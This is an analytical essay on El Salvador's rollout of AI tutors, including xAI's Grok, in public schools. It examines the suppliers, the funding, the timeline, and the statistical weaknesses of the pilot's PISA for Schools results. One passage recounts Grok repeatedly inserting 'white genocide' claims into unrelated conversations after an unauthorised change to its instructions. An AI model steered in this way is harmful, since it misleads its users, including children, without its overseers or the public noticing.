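Every government decides what its schools teach, but El Salvador's also regulates individual words. In October 2025, the education ministry banned inclusive language, including forms such as "amigue" and "niñe", from educational content. Teachers' organisations replied that schools had more urgent problems, according to El Salvador Now's *Docentes del lenguaje inclusivo* (2025). A tutor that follows the national curriculum would presumably have to follow the ban as well. The ministry could exert the same control through textbooks, but a tutor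 would be harder for outsiders to monitor. Every child gets the same textbook, and any parent or journalist can read it, whereas a tutor writes a new answer for each child, in private, and its developers can change its instructions overnight. If it started to describe the state of emergency only as a triumph, people outside the schools might not find out for months.

The objection is that the tutor can be steered, that outsiders would struggle to detect or stop this, and that children would believe what they read. It applies even if nobody is planning propaganda. A small change has steered Grok before. In May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, after what xAI called an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed quickly because Grok was replying in public on X. A ten-year-old working alone on a tablet is much less likely to notice,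 or to know whom to tell.

Musk's side has an indirect reply, that other companies' models are the political ones. IBTimes UK reports that Musk supported Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, when she complained that some AI tools in schools were left-leaning. Her complaint rests on the critics' main premise, that whoever makes the model can influence what children learn. It also suggests that no supplier would satisfy everyone.

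Replacing xAI with another supplier would remove Musk's influence but not the government's. Limiting the tutor to subjects like math, which leave little room for propaganda, would do more, but neither text of the agreement includes such a limit. For history and civics, xAI could publish the tutor's instructions, as it does for its consumer chatbot, and let outside researchers ask the tutor the same questions every month. Bukele's government, which has seldom welcomed scrutiny, would have to agree to this.

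### A whole school population is the test group

Rafael Aguirre, secretary of a doctors' union, said in 2026 that El Salvador had become a "testing lab" again, as it had with bitcoin. He was talking about DoctorSV, the health app that the government built with Google, but the complaint applies equally to the schools. Officials describe the country in similar terms but consider this a good thing. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) sets Aguirre's complaint beside a boast by Stacy Herbert, director of the National Bitcoin Office, who called the country "the World's AI Sandbox" and contrasted it with places that build "regulatory walls". Bukele had called it a "testbed".

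Critics can say that children cannot refuse to take part and will be the ones harmed if two years of school time go into a poor tutor, while xAI gets datasets, new methods and a showcase for other governments either way. Supporters answer that Salvadoran children also get the tutor years before anyone else. Both could be true, so the strength of the criticism depends largely on whether people elsewhere could have learned as much from a smaller test.

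The ministry would almost certainly have learned more by first giving Grok to a few hundred schools chosen at random and comparing their students with those in similar schools that had to wait. A rollout to every school exposes far more children to the tutor if it turns out to be bad and, once complete, leaves no schools for comparison. Bukele's "testbed" is therefore badly designed even as a test, and this is the critics' strongest point.

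The complaint about using a foreign company also applies to other countries. An article carried by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, describes governments around the world racing to put AI into schools, driven partly by American technology companies. It cites an agreement to provide OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu to 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan, though that agreement starts with adults rather than pupils. *El Salvador* (Jouli, 2026), published by the Latin American news site NODAL, describes the Salvadoran case in grander terms, as digital education under the rules of a new financial and technological aristocracy.

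Switching to OpenAI or Google would still leave the schools dependent on a foreign company. In *La llegada de la IA a la educación en AL* (2025), the Organization of Ibero-American States and the education programme ProFuturo call for public and private funding to help Latin America build its own AI capacity. That would take years, but the ministry could reduce its dependence sooner by running an openly downloadable model on servers it controls. Salvadorans may not fully trust the government to do this, because in 2021, as Global Voices notes, people reported that its bitcoin wallet app was using their personal data without permission.

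### What the critics would accept

María Elena Enríquez, a master's student in communication at the Universidad Centroamericana in San Salvador, argues in *La IA en la educación salvadoreña* (2026) that official announcements contain "strategic silences" about infrastructure, teacher training, data protection and evaluation. She does not accuse the government of hiding these subjects deliberately. Her argument supports going more slowly, and would apply to any company's model. She would accept AI in schools under conditions, and thinks it could improve learning with careful planning, continuous training and open debate.

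Enríquez also points to Sweden, which went back towards printed books after years of investing heavily in screens. The example is weaker than it looks because Sweden's debate was mostly about reading on screens, not AI tutors, and one of her main sources for it is a proposal for a new digitalisation strategy.

Other critics doubt the technology itself. After a year-long study, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, concluded that on the current path the risks of generative AI to students outweigh the benefits, though its *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026) adds that it is not too late to change course. IBTimes UK mentions teachers in rural Colombia who blamed Meta's chatbots for low grades and failed exams. Students could use those general chatbots to get answers, so a tutor that withholds the answer might do better. Education International, the global federation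 of teachers' unions, is less critical. Its *Reinventando nuestro futuro*, a report on a conference of more than 200 union leaders, teachers and specialists, uses the slogan "human-centred" AI, which could include a tutor under a teacher's direction.

Critics also disagree about age. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI set 13 as the minimum age for using it in the classroom. In El Salvador, that limit would exclude most children in the first six grades, and probably more than half of the million students xAI promised to reach. Critics who follow the limit would reject any AI tutor for a seven-year-old, however good it was, while those who want only a safer model or a slower rollout could accept one that passed its tests.

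## What is running in the schools, and how much of it is Grok

Bukele says more than 1,000 Salvadoran public schools now have AI tutors. Neither xAI nor the education ministry appears to have published how many of those schools use Grok, and the first tutors reached classrooms months before xAI's involvement was announced.

### From ten schools to a thousand

Estrategia & Negocios traces the reform to ten schools in 2024, though those schools may not have had AI tutors yet. The pilot in 171 schools followed around mid-2025. According to Minero, Bukele wrote on 5 September 2026 that the pilot had run for just over a year, that the programme had since spread to more than 1,000 schools, and that it would reach every public school within 18 months. Estrategia & Negocios still gave the figure as 1,000 on 12 October, which seems to be the most recent count.

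Much of the detail about the rollout comes from the outlet El Salvador in English, which is friendly to the government, but other outlets report the same numbers. Graterol's *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para transformar la educación pública* also says the reform starts in 171 schools and combines technology with teacher training, new teaching methods and monitoring. But the school counts all seem to come from the government, so their agreement suggests only that journalists copied them correctly. Nobody outside the government appears to have checked them.

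Bukele has not explained what a school needs to be counted, but Los Toles, a school in the western department of Ahuachapán, gives some idea. On 15 September 2026 he reopened it after a renovation he had promised a year earlier, and told the education minister to install the technology immediately, according to Diario La Página's *Nayib Bukele anuncia tutores con inteligencia artificial para nueva escuela* (2026). Diario La Página's *Estudiantes de Los Toles ya trabajan con tutores impulsados con IA* (2026) describes students using the new devices in class three days later. That speed is impressive, but it also means that some of the 1,000 schools may have used the tutor for only days or weeks when Bukele counted them.

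The student numbers are less reliable. In July 2026, El Salvador in English reported, citing the World Bank, that the reform was benefiting more than 500,000 students, half of the million that xAI had promised to reach. In October, Estrategia & Negocios wrote that the reform "busca beneficiar" (seeks to benefit) about 500,000, which is easier to believe. Salvadoran public schools average about 200 students, so 1,000 typical schools would have about 200,000. To reach half a million, they would need an average of 500 each. The government may well have started with large schools in towns, where the internet is better, but the figure looks more like a target than a count of current users. It also covers the whole reform, and nobody has published a separate count of students who use Grok.

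| Date | What happened | What is public about Grok's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The reform starts in ten schools | None; the agreement was still in the future |
| Around mid-2025 | The pilot begins in 171 schools | None; the agreement was still in the future |
| 11 December 2025 | xAI and the government announce their agreement | Promised for more than 5,000 schools in two years |
| 31 March 2026 | The World Bank approves the AprendES loan | Not mentioned in the Bank's announcement |
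| June 2026 | Pilot students sit PISA for Schools | Unknown |
| 30 August 2026 | Musk writes that Grok is "providing schooling" | No number of schools, grades or students |
| 5 September 2026 | Bukele counts more than 1,000 schools and promises the rest in 18 months | Not mentioned in his post |

### Who supplies the tutors

El Salvador in English names Kira Learning, I Hate Flying Bugs and Grok, but says only that the tutoring software is being "developed with" them. Musk and Jen Kha have said publicly that Grok is in Salvadoran schools, but only this site seems to name the other two. The list is probably right, because a site that supports Bukele has little reason to invent two obscure foreign suppliers, especially when their involvement would mean Grok deserves less credit than Musk has claimed for it.

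Kira Learning sells teaching software to American schools. Andrew Ng, whose fund has invested in the company, writes in *The AI Revolution Comes to Grade-School Classrooms* that the product gives students videos, automatically marked quizzes, and a chatbot that responds to questions without giving away the homework answers. I Hate Flying Bugs is a South Korean company that became known for online tutoring for secondary students, in which human teachers use software to follow each student's work.

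Kira and I Hate Flying Bugs already had learning platforms, while xAI's main product is a model. The simplest way to combine them would be for one of the two companies to run the platform and for Grok to generate some of its text. But the three companies could also be serving different grades or groups of schools, or the ministry could be using the other two companies' platforms while xAI is still developing its tutor. Any of these arrangements would fit the phrase "developed with", so Grok might be generating nearly every reply that Salvadoran students read, or none.

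Press reports don't make clear whether children use the chatbot itself, although the original promise was about the "Grok chatbot", according to Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025).

The dates limit how much the pilot can have used Grok. The Salvadoran school year ends in November and the next one starts around the beginning of February, so the pilot's 2025 classes were over before xAI and the government announced their agreement. Unless xAI was already supplying schools before the announcement, some other software must have done the tutoring in 2025, and no pilot student used Grok in class before February 2026. The same students sat PISA for Schools in June, so they can have used Grok in class for at most about five months before the test, and for that long only if it was ready on the first day of term.

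Grok had probably reached at least some classrooms by the end of August 2026. In the exchange that Martínez reported, Musk and Kha both spoke of it as already in use there, and Musk is in a position to know. Neither said how many schools had it. Diario La Página did not name a supplier in either of its articles about Los Toles.

It is not publicly known when Grok arrived in Salvadoran schools, which grades and subjects it covers, how many students use it, or whether they type to it directly.

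In August 2025, four months before the xAI announcement, the government's National Agency for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA) said it would put a locally developed AI tutor into public schools by the second quarter of 2026. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Launches Sovereign AI Tutor Program to Revolutionize Public Education* (2025) reported that the system would process all its data inside the country and avoid the cost of foreign subscriptions. It would also be modular, which should make its parts easier to replace individually.

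The list of suppliers that El Salvador in English published a year later does not include the agency's tutor. The government may have dropped the tutor when xAI became involved, or it may have kept the local platform and connected foreign models to it. In the second case, the promise to process everything within El Salvador would be hard to keep unless xAI agreed to run Grok on computers there.

The ministry's device programme, Enlaces con la Educación (Links with Education), was running on Google's platforms in November 2025, according to El Salvador Info. A child could conceivably log in through Google, open an exercise on Kira's platform and read an explanation that Grok generated. The child, and perhaps the teacher, would then have trouble telling a parent which AI the school uses.

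### What happens in a lesson

According to Minero, the tutor supplements ordinary classes. It can set exercises, answer questions, repeat explanations and adjust the work to a student's level. Students can get help without waiting for the teacher, and new work if they finish early.

In a mathematics lesson on that model, the teacher might log in and explain percentages to the whole class before the students open the tutor on their tablets. The tutor has them calculate the price of a $15 shirt after a 20 percent discount. One girl answers $14.80, having taken off 20 cents instead of 20 percent. The tutor shows her how to find 20 percent of 15 and sets a similar problem with a price of $10. If she makes the same mistake again, it explains the idea another way, perhaps with a drawing of ten equal boxes. A boy who has answered everything correctly is already working out the original price of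 a shirt from its sale price. The teacher logs out at the end of the lesson.

The suppliers have not published how their software chooses the next exercise in Salvadoran schools. A crude system moves students up a level after a few right answers in a row and down again after a few wrong ones. A better one estimates the student's ability in each skill separately, so a child who is good at fractions but weak at decimals gets more practice with decimals. The two would look similar in a ten-minute demonstration, but over a school year the crude system would waste a lot of the child's time on things the child can already do.

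Teachers must log in and out, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s AI Education Pilot Coincides With Teacher Attendance Rising* (2026), and this gives the ministry a record of who turned up. What teachers see on their own screens is less clear. Estrategia & Negocios mentions support tools for teachers and real-time tracking of learning, which could mean anything from a table of scores to specific advice.

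Kira's American software is at the more useful end of that range. In Ng's example, a student writing code puts a dollar sign in a variable name, which the language does not allow. The system shows the teacher the error and suggests asking the student which characters a name can contain. The equivalent in the percentages lesson would be a message that six students are subtracting the percentage as if it were cents. A teacher with 30 students doesn't have time to read 30 conversations, but can act on a message like that within a minute by stopping the class and going over the point again. But Ng was describing computer science lessons in the United States, and Kira may have built something quite different for El Salvador.

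The weekly hours of tutoring are also not public. Twenty minutes a week would come to about 13 hours over a 40-week school year, while an hour a day would come to about 200, and a school could accurately report having AI tutors in either case. There is no public list of subjects either. AprendES concentrates on reading and mathematics, which would be the obvious subjects to start with.

The evidence on which grades use the chatbot is only slightly clearer. PISA for Schools tests 15-year-olds, so some of the pilot schools must teach teenagers. AprendES as a whole covers grades 2 to 11, but children in grade 2 may be getting printed worksheets and a better-trained teacher with no chatbot.

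The tutor is also one of many changes being made in the schools, and Grok is at most one supplier's contribution to it. Los Toles got new classrooms, a dining room, a kitchen, play areas, accessible toilets, a collection of books and the new curriculum, and the government opened a new road to the area on the same day. Elsewhere the reform includes teacher training, support for principals and regular monitoring. Diario Co Latino reported that the ministry also began recruiting in-person tutors in September.

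### Devices and connections

The ministry gives tablets and computers to students at all grade levels, and AprendES will pay for more devices and for internet access. The legislature has also added $9,515,800 to the 2026 budget for a connectivity programme run by the president's innovation office. Dinero reported that about $7.4 million of this comes from loans the Inter-American Development Bank had already approved, and about $2.1 million from a European Union grant. The money will pay for internet service, tablets, laptops, backup batteries, online training, audits and evaluation, and some of it will go to health clinics.

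Even if the clinics got none of the $9.5 million, the roughly 4,000 schools still without the tutor would get only about $2,400 each. A school could use that to buy a dozen tablets at $200 each or four years of internet at $50 a month, but not both. Most of the equipment for these schools will have to come from AprendES, the ministry's own budget or the other lenders.

The connection may be less of an obstacle than it sounds if the tutor works mainly in text. A 200-word reply is only a couple of kilobytes, so a modest connection could carry a whole class's conversations. But thirty children streaming separate videos at one megabit per second each would need 30 megabits per second, which many rural schools will not have. The ministry told lawmakers it had already produced videos, digital books and games. It could store those on the devices in advance and save the connection for the tutor.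 Outages are harder to work around because the tutor stops when the connection goes down.

The government chose the 171 pilot schools partly for their connections, buildings and teacher preparation, so the remaining schools will on average be worse in all three, according to El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* (2026).

### The money

The World Bank's loan of $501,253,133 is the largest known source of outside money for the reform. It funds part of a government programme that Early Warning System puts at $1,065.35 million. The other $564 million or so has to come from the Salvadoran budget or other lenders. The legislature ratified the loan with 56 votes. The programme runs from 2026 to 2031 (World Bank, 2026). Spread over five years, its total budget would be about $213 million a year, or $213 per student if it reached all one million. An AI tutor at an illustrative dollar a month per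 student would cost less than 6 percent of that.

A loan that pays for results assigns a sum of money to each target, and someone independent of the ministry checks whether the country has met it. Suppose a hypothetical agreement assigned $20 million to getting 1,000 schools online. If the checkers found working connections in 800, the government might receive $16 million, and it could earn the rest by connecting the other 200 later. Some targets pay out only if the country meets them in full. The government usually has to spend its own money first, so it carries much of the risk of failure.

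This gives the ministry a good reason to make sure that schools use what it buys, but it could also distort the ministry's priorities. If a target rewards the share of teachers or students who log in each week, officials will push for log-ins, and a class that opens the tutor and ignores it will count as a success. Targets for reading and mathematics are harder to meet just by getting classes to log in.

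AprendES can't have paid for the start of the pilot, which began the year before the Bank approved the loan. CAF may have helped pay for it. Dinero reported that the legislature's finance committee had backed a CAF loan of up to $100 million for a project to modernise the school system, expected to benefit more than 100,000 students and 2,000 teachers. The loan would pay for building work, tablets, computers, and AI to help teachers. The World Bank said that the pilot students took their test as part of the "Proyecto de Modernización Educativa" (Educational Modernisation Project). The names are similar enough to suggest that CAF's money funded at least some of the pilot schools, but the projects could be separate.

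There is no public evidence that any of these loans has paid for Grok. The World Bank's announcement does not mention xAI, and neither do Dinero's reports on the two loans. If Kha was right that El Salvador got Grok for free, the government may have nothing to pay, at least for now.

A payment would also be hard to trace, because the World Bank pays when targets are met and does not match its money to particular purchases. The loan documents could record how many schools had a working tutor without showing who supplied it. The ministry's own contracts and invoices would be a better place to look.

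Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could also earn money from the reform without charging for Grok. It sells satellite internet through Starlink, which is well suited to remote schools with no cable nearby. No public document shows that the ministry has chosen Starlink for the schools, but if it did, giving away the tutor could make commercial sense for SpaceX.

### How fast the rest would have to go

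Bukele's 18 months run from early September 2026 to early March 2028. If about 4,000 of the 5,000 schools have yet to join, the government has to add some 220 a month. The program took about 14 months to grow from the first 171 schools to 1,000, or roughly 60 a month. If the expansion started only with the 2026 school year, the pace was closer to 120. The remaining schools would have to join two to four times as fast as before.

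The other 4,000 schools also look harder to serve. If the first 1,000 really have 500,000 students, the rest have about 125 each. Each school still needs its own connection, equipment and trained staff, so the cost per child will go up. El Salvador in English reports that Bukele expects differences in infrastructure, connectivity and teachers' ability to adapt to affect the results as the programme grows.

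Renovation can't keep up with that timetable. The government's building programme, Dos Escuelas por Día (Two Schools a Day), would finish about 1,100 schools in 18 months if it renovated two a day, but by the teachers' count the government had handed back only 140 by October 2026. Most of the remaining schools will have to get the tutor in their current buildings. That needn't stop the rollout, since tablets work in old buildings that are dry and have electricity, but few of these schools will get everything that Los Toles got.

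The government could still meet the deadline in the narrow sense of installing the equipment. The Los Toles installation took three days, so a few dozen teams working in parallel could equip ten schools a day. They could also use the long holidays, when the classrooms are empty. Training is slower, because the teachers have to come back, try the tutor with a class and get help when it goes wrong.

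March 2028 is about three months after xAI's two-year deadline of December 2027. The delay hardly matters, because December and January fall in the school holidays and students would lose only a few weeks with the tutor. It matters more that xAI promised Grok, while Bukele's September promise was for a programme with AI tutors from unnamed suppliers. He could put a tutor into every school by March 2028 using only Kira's software, which would leave xAI's promise unmet.

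## What the pilot's test scores show

In June 2026, 1,198 students from the 171 pilot schools took PISA for Schools, an OECD test for individual schools. Bukele announced on 5 September that they had done about as well in reading, mathematics and science as the average German or Swedish student in PISA 2022. El Salvador had finished near the bottom of that round, so this would be an extraordinary result.

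Supporters have cited the result as evidence that these students scored well, that the reform raised their scores, and that the AI tutor raised their scores. The evidence that the students scored well is fairly good. There is much less evidence that the reform raised their scores, and nobody seems to have measured the tutor's effect separately.

### The test and the people who ran it

Students taking PISA for Schools spend about two hours answering questions on a computer and another half hour on a questionnaire about their home and school. The test uses the same framework and scoring scale as PISA, so a school can compare its results with those of whole countries, according to the OECD's *PISA for Schools* web page. Bukele's comparison with Germany and Sweden is therefore a legitimate use of the test, although the OECD does not want the results used for league tables or marketing.

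PISA and PISA for Schools differ mainly in who takes them. For PISA, the organisers start with a sample of schools meant to represent the whole country. At each school they choose 42 of the 15-year-olds, each with an equal chance, or take all of them if there are fewer, according to the OECD. Minimum participation rates limit the distortion if weaker students stay away. In PISA for Schools, a ministry can enter the schools it is interested in. *PISA vs. PISA for Schools* (Alas, 2026) warned Salvadoran readers that the two sets of results do not represent the country's students in the same way. PISA for Schools also covers a narrower range of skills, and the OECD calls it a complement to PISA, "never" a replacement.

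Rodas (2026), in *Alumnos salvadoreños destacan en prueba PISA aplicada a 171 escuelas*, called the assessment an independent measurement. This is only partly right, because the education ministry, which runs the pilot, is also the OECD's accredited test provider in El Salvador. With OECD support, a test provider recruits the schools, prepares the enrolment data, and hires and trains the people who mark the written answers. The OECD checks and analyses the data and can refuse to approve a report if the quality is poor. Other governments, including those of Malta and the Philippines, have the same arrangement, and there is no public evidence that the Salvadoran ministry tampered with anything. But the OECD's checks mostly protect the scoring, and the ministry had much more influence over which students took the test.

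It is not publicly known who paid for the testing. The OECD charges a fee to cover its costs, and the test provider also has local costs. Schools often take part for free when the provider is a government agency. One of the reform's lenders may have paid.

### Seven students per school

The pilot tested 1,198 students, an average of about seven per school. The OECD normally issues a report on a school only if at least 42 of its students took the test, and it recommends inviting 55 because some will be absent. *OECD Test for Schools*, a page from the test supplier Janison, also describes a random sample of at least 42. With 42 students per school, the pilot would have tested 7,182. The OECD can make exceptions for smaller groups. Its rules allow an average for a network of schools only alongside reports on the individual schools, so it presumably made many exceptions in El Salvador.

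The results are nearly useless for finding out which pilot schools did well, because seven students are too few to judge a school by. Suppose that scores within a school have a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out they are) of 70 points. The average score of seven randomly chosen students then has a standard error of 70/√7, or about 26 points, so it could be 50 points too high or too low. With 42 students, the standard error would be about 11 points.

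The average for all 1,198 students has a margin of error of less than ten points either way, even after allowing for the tendency of students at the same school to get similar scores. Chance in which students were selected can't explain an average at Germany's level.

That calculation assumes the students were drawn at random. But Rodas calls the 1,198 students "voluntarios" (volunteers), and it is unclear from the coverage what they volunteered for. Perhaps their parents only had to sign a consent form, which would introduce little bias. But if teachers asked who wanted to represent the school in an international exam, the strongest students were probably the first to volunteer.

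The number of eligible students also matters. The test is for students aged between 15 years and 3 months and 16 years and 2 months. A typical Salvadoran public school has about 200 students across a dozen or so year groups, so it might have 15 of the right age, or fewer if teenagers have dropped out. Seven students would be about half of that group. At a large school in San Salvador, seven could be one in twenty of those eligible, and at a very small school they could be all of them. The ministry had to prepare enrolment data for the test, so it should be able to publish the share of eligible students who took it.

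### The gap between the pilot and the country

The pilot's scores do not seem to be public. Bukele, the World Bank and the officials who presented the results on 8 September all described them by comparison with other countries. According to El Salvador in English, Miriam Preckler, director of education at the lender CAF, said that the students' performance was comparable to Germany's and higher in some areas, and called the mathematics and reading results particularly positive. Without the scores, readers cannot tell whether "comparable" means, say, five points below Germany or twenty.

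The OECD average for 2022 is a reasonable stand-in for the missing scores, since Germany and Sweden both exceeded it by about a dozen points or less in each subject. Mexico News Daily's *Mexican students have fallen behind in test scores since 2018* gives that average as 472 in mathematics. Adding Mexico's shortfalls to its scores gives averages of 476 in reading and 485 in science.

El Salvador's national PISA scores in 2025 were 346 in mathematics and 385 in science, according to the OECD tables cited in *PISA en América Latina y el Caribe 2025*, a note by Arias Ortiz, Giambruno and colleagues for the Inter-American Development Bank. El Salvador in English swapped the two scores. The mathematics score of 346 also fits the reported gain of three points, because Centroamérica360's *Guatemala y El Salvador con los niveles más bajo en conocimiento* gives the 2022 score as 343.

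| Subject | El Salvador, 2022 | El Salvador, 2025 | OECD average, 2022 | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 343 | 346 | 472 | 126 |
| Reading | about 364 | 366 | 476 | 110 |
| Science | about 373 | 385 | 485 | 100 |

(The 2022 scores for reading and science are the 2025 scores minus the reported gains, so rounding may put them a point out.)

If the pilot students matched the OECD average, they were 100 to 126 points ahead of the Salvadoran students who had taken PISA a year earlier. Arias Ortiz and colleagues cite the OECD's rule of thumb that 20 points equal about a year of learning, which would make the gap five to six years.

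The pilot schools' lead over other public schools must be larger than their lead over the national average, because that average includes private schools. El Salvador Perspectives' *Bukele builds 2 schools per day, but what is taught inside?* (2025) cites Salvadoran academic Alexia Ávalos, who observed that the country's public school students had some of the lowest results in PISA 2022.

Converting the gap into standard deviations allows comparison with the results of other education programmes. PISA's designers originally set the scale so that the standard deviation across OECD students was 100 points, which makes the gap 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations. Scores usually vary less in low-performing countries. If the standard deviation in El Salvador is 80 points, the gap is 1.25 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the average pilot student did better than roughly 89 to 94 percent of Salvadoran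 students who take PISA. Trials of education programmes seldom find gains of more than a few tenths of a standard deviation.

### The national results came out in the same week

The OECD published the PISA 2025 results on 8 September, three days after Bukele's announcement. El Salvador had gained 12 points in science, three in mathematics and two in reading since 2022. The OECD's *Executive summary* lists El Salvador among the countries that improved in science. The gains in mathematics and reading are probably too small to distinguish from no change.

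Even a small gain was unusual, because average scores across OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics between 2015 and 2025 (OECD, 2026). El Salvador still scored 117 points below the OECD average in mathematics and 97 below in science. An opinion piece, Diario Co Latino's *Qué consideraciones debemos estimar de los resultados de la prueba PISA* (2026), called the national results disastrous. That is harsh on a country that improved while others declined, but its scores are certainly very low. Rodas notes that 62.8 percent of the Salvadoran students tested in 2022 were low performers.

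Education minister Karla Trigueros said that the reforms, including more devices and the use of AI, had contributed to the country's progress. AI tutors can hardly have affected the national PISA scores. The pilot started around the middle of 2025, the year students took the test, in 171 of more than 5,000 schools. Even if every pilot student had gained 100 points before the test, the national average would have risen by only about three points.

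The ministry presented the two sets of results together, which made them easy to confuse. Tanja Vujicic, who manages PISA for Schools at the OECD, said at a school in San Salvador that she was one of the only people bringing a country good news. Diario La Página's *PISA for Schools destaca resultados excepcionales de 171 centros educativos salvadoreños* (2026) applied her remarks about resisting the international decline to the pilot schools, while El Salvador in English applied them to the national results. The second reading makes more sense because the pilot schools had taken the test only once, and a trend requires at least two results. The headline of Gómez Villegas's article in a Colombian newspaper went further, saying that El Salvador had reached the educational levels of Sweden and Germany "con 171 escuelas públicas" (with 171 public schools).

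### How the schools got in

In an earlier, more careful statement, the World Bank called the results surprising and very encouraging but said they did not yet apply to the whole school system, Periódico Equilibrium reported. According to Minero, the Bank also pointed to the coming PISA results for a broader picture. The Bank has an interest in good news because it lends money for the reform, so its caveats are more persuasive than its praise.

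Bukele accepted the main criticism on 7 September. "We never claimed that these results represent the national average," he wrote, Carranza reported. He added that the scores did not prove that El Salvador had results like Germany's or Sweden's, or that every school had changed. He also acknowledged that picking schools with good conditions and willing communities creates a selection effect, but maintained that the comparison was a fact backed by an OECD assessment.

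Critics suspected that the ministry had chosen its best students. He replied that the pilot's students were ordinary Salvadoran children and did not come from elite private schools, according to El Salvador in English. Diario La Página adds that schools were not chosen for exceptional academic results.

Even if all of this is true, the selection effect can still be large. A public school with a good internet connection is more likely to be in a town, where parents tend to earn more and have more schooling. A school that volunteers for a demanding new programme probably has an energetic principal. Such a school can have better students than the average one even if it wasn't selected by grades.

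### How much selection could explain

*Correcting Selection Bias in Standardized Test Comparisons* (2023) describes an imaginary country whose PISA sample misses rural students and vocational schools and covers only 70 percent of the 15-year-olds it should. If the missing 30 percent were the weakest students, the country's average would be half a standard deviation too high. In El Salvador, that would be 40 points, assuming a standard deviation of 80. The pilot left out schools with poor internet connections, which are mostly rural, so it missed many of the same kinds of students.

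Family background gives another way to estimate the effect of choosing better-equipped schools. In PISA 2025, the socio-economically best-off quarter of students scored 85 points higher in science than the worst-off quarter across OECD countries. The difference was 69 points in the Dominican Republic, whose scores are closer to El Salvador's, according to Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic students post low scores in math, reading and science* (2026). The best-off quarter should therefore be above the national average by about half the gap between these groups, or roughly 40 points. This is a generous estimate for the pilot because it treats every student tested as a member of the best-off quarter, even though the schools were public.

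The choice of students within each school comes on top of that. If scores follow a normal curve, the expected lead of the students who take the test over all eligible students is

lead = r × (φ(z) / p) × s

Here p is the share of eligible students who take part, and s is the standard deviation of scores within a school, again 70 points. The cutoff z is the point on the normal curve with a share p of students above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. The correlation r measures how closely taking part is related to scoring well. It is 1 if the school sends exactly its best students and 0 if it picks them at random. If half the students take part, φ(z)/p is 0.8, and if one in six do, it is 1.5.

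| Who took the test at each school | Lead from choice of schools | Lead from choice of students | Total | Share of the 100 to 126-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible, or a random sample | 40 | 0 | 40 | 32–40% |
| Half, with stronger students a little keener (r = 0.3) | 40 | 17 | 57 | 45–57% |
| One in six, with stronger students a little keener (r = 0.3) | 40 | 32 | 72 | 57–72% |
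| The best half | 40 | 56 | 96 | 76–96% |
| The best sixth | 40 | 105 | 145 | More than all of it |

By these rough figures, who took the test could matter more than which schools were in the pilot. If students were picked at random within each school, selection would explain at most about 40 percent of the gap, and probably less, because few public schools have only well-off students. If the schools sent their best students, selection could explain nearly all of it.

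The students who took the test were probably a stronger group than the second row assumes. In that row, selection leaves 43 to 69 points unexplained, or two to three and a half years of learning. The pilot had run for only a little over a year, with a long holiday in the middle, so its students had been in class for about ten months. A reform that produced three extra years of learning in that time would be among the most successful in the history of education.

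The reform may still have achieved something. Even a gain of 20 points, an excellent result equal to a full extra year of learning, would go undetected within this gap.

### Whether the reform raised the scores

The best way to find out whether the pilot schools were already ahead would be to look at their results from before the reform. Rodas reports that El Salvador had never used PISA for Schools before June 2026, so there are no earlier scores on the same test. The ministry might be able to use 2024 results from AVANZO, the national exam for students finishing secondary school. That exam would not cover the same students, or schools that stop at the ninth grade, but a large lead in 2024 would be informative.

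The pilot appears to have had no comparison schools either. The ministry could have tested students at 50 similar schools outside the pilot in the same week of June. If those students had also reached the German level, the kind of school and student involved would explain the pilot's scores, whereas scores 60 points lower would make the case for the reform much stronger.

Some of this information probably exists already. The students filled in a questionnaire about their families and homes, so the ministry or the OECD could compare them with students from similar backgrounds who took PISA 2025. That comparison would remove much of the effect of family income, but not the effect of being keen enough to volunteer. The OECD also requires the test provider to report on how it ran the test, and that report may explain how the ministry recruited the 1,198 students.

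Students in the pilot may have had advantages during the test itself, too. PISA for Schools runs on computers, and they use tablets and computers in class, so they would have lost less time working out how to answer. They may also have tried harder. PISA results don't affect grades, so many teenagers don't try their hardest, but a volunteer who knows the president is interested in the result is likely to take the test more seriously.

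### Teachers came to work more often

The most concrete change reported from the pilot schools is a rise in teacher attendance, which has little to do with AI. El Salvador in English reports that, according to Bukele, attendance rose from 76 percent to 97 percent during the programme, which had compulsory log-ins.

In a 200-day school year, a teacher with 76 percent attendance is present for 152 days, and one with 97 percent attendance is present for 194. That is 42 more days, or 28 percent more teaching. If students learn in proportion to the days their teacher is there, and a normal year is worth 20 points, better attendance would add five or six points a year. That would be a good result for most programmes that buy tablets, but it would account for only about one twentieth of the gap between the pilot students and the country.

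Some of the reported increase may come from a change in how the ministry counted. The published accounts do not explain how it measured the 76 percent, which may not have been based on log-ins. A teacher can also log in and then do very little, though the same was true of signing a paper register.

Bukele is right to count attendance towards the programme's effect when judging whether the reform works. But attendance isn't evidence that schools need an AI tutor, because a ministry can make teachers sign in without buying one. Rural schools could have a fingerprint reader or phone app for signing in years before their internet connection is good enough for Grok.

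### What is left for the AI tutor

Bukele admits that nobody has separated the tutor's effect from that of the rest of the reform. The ministry could do this by giving a group of schools everything except the tutor, then randomly choosing some of them to get the tutor too. Apart from chance, any later difference in scores between the two groups would be due to the tutor.

The World Bank is being more careful in Peru, where a randomised trial is testing how to design AI tutors so that students keep the skills they gain. In earlier work there, the Bank found that the teaching methods and instructions built around a model mattered more than how advanced the model was, and that putting technology in schools seldom improves learning by itself (World Bank). If the same holds in El Salvador, good results from the pilot would not show that a different tutor would do as well in schools without the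 same support.

The case for Grok in particular is even weaker, because pilot students had used it in class for at most about five months before the test, and may not have used it at all. The pilot's software suppliers may have records of how long each student spent with the tutor, which would make it easy to check whether heavier users scored higher. They probably did, but hard-working students would use any tutor more, so their higher scores would be poor evidence that the tutor helped them.

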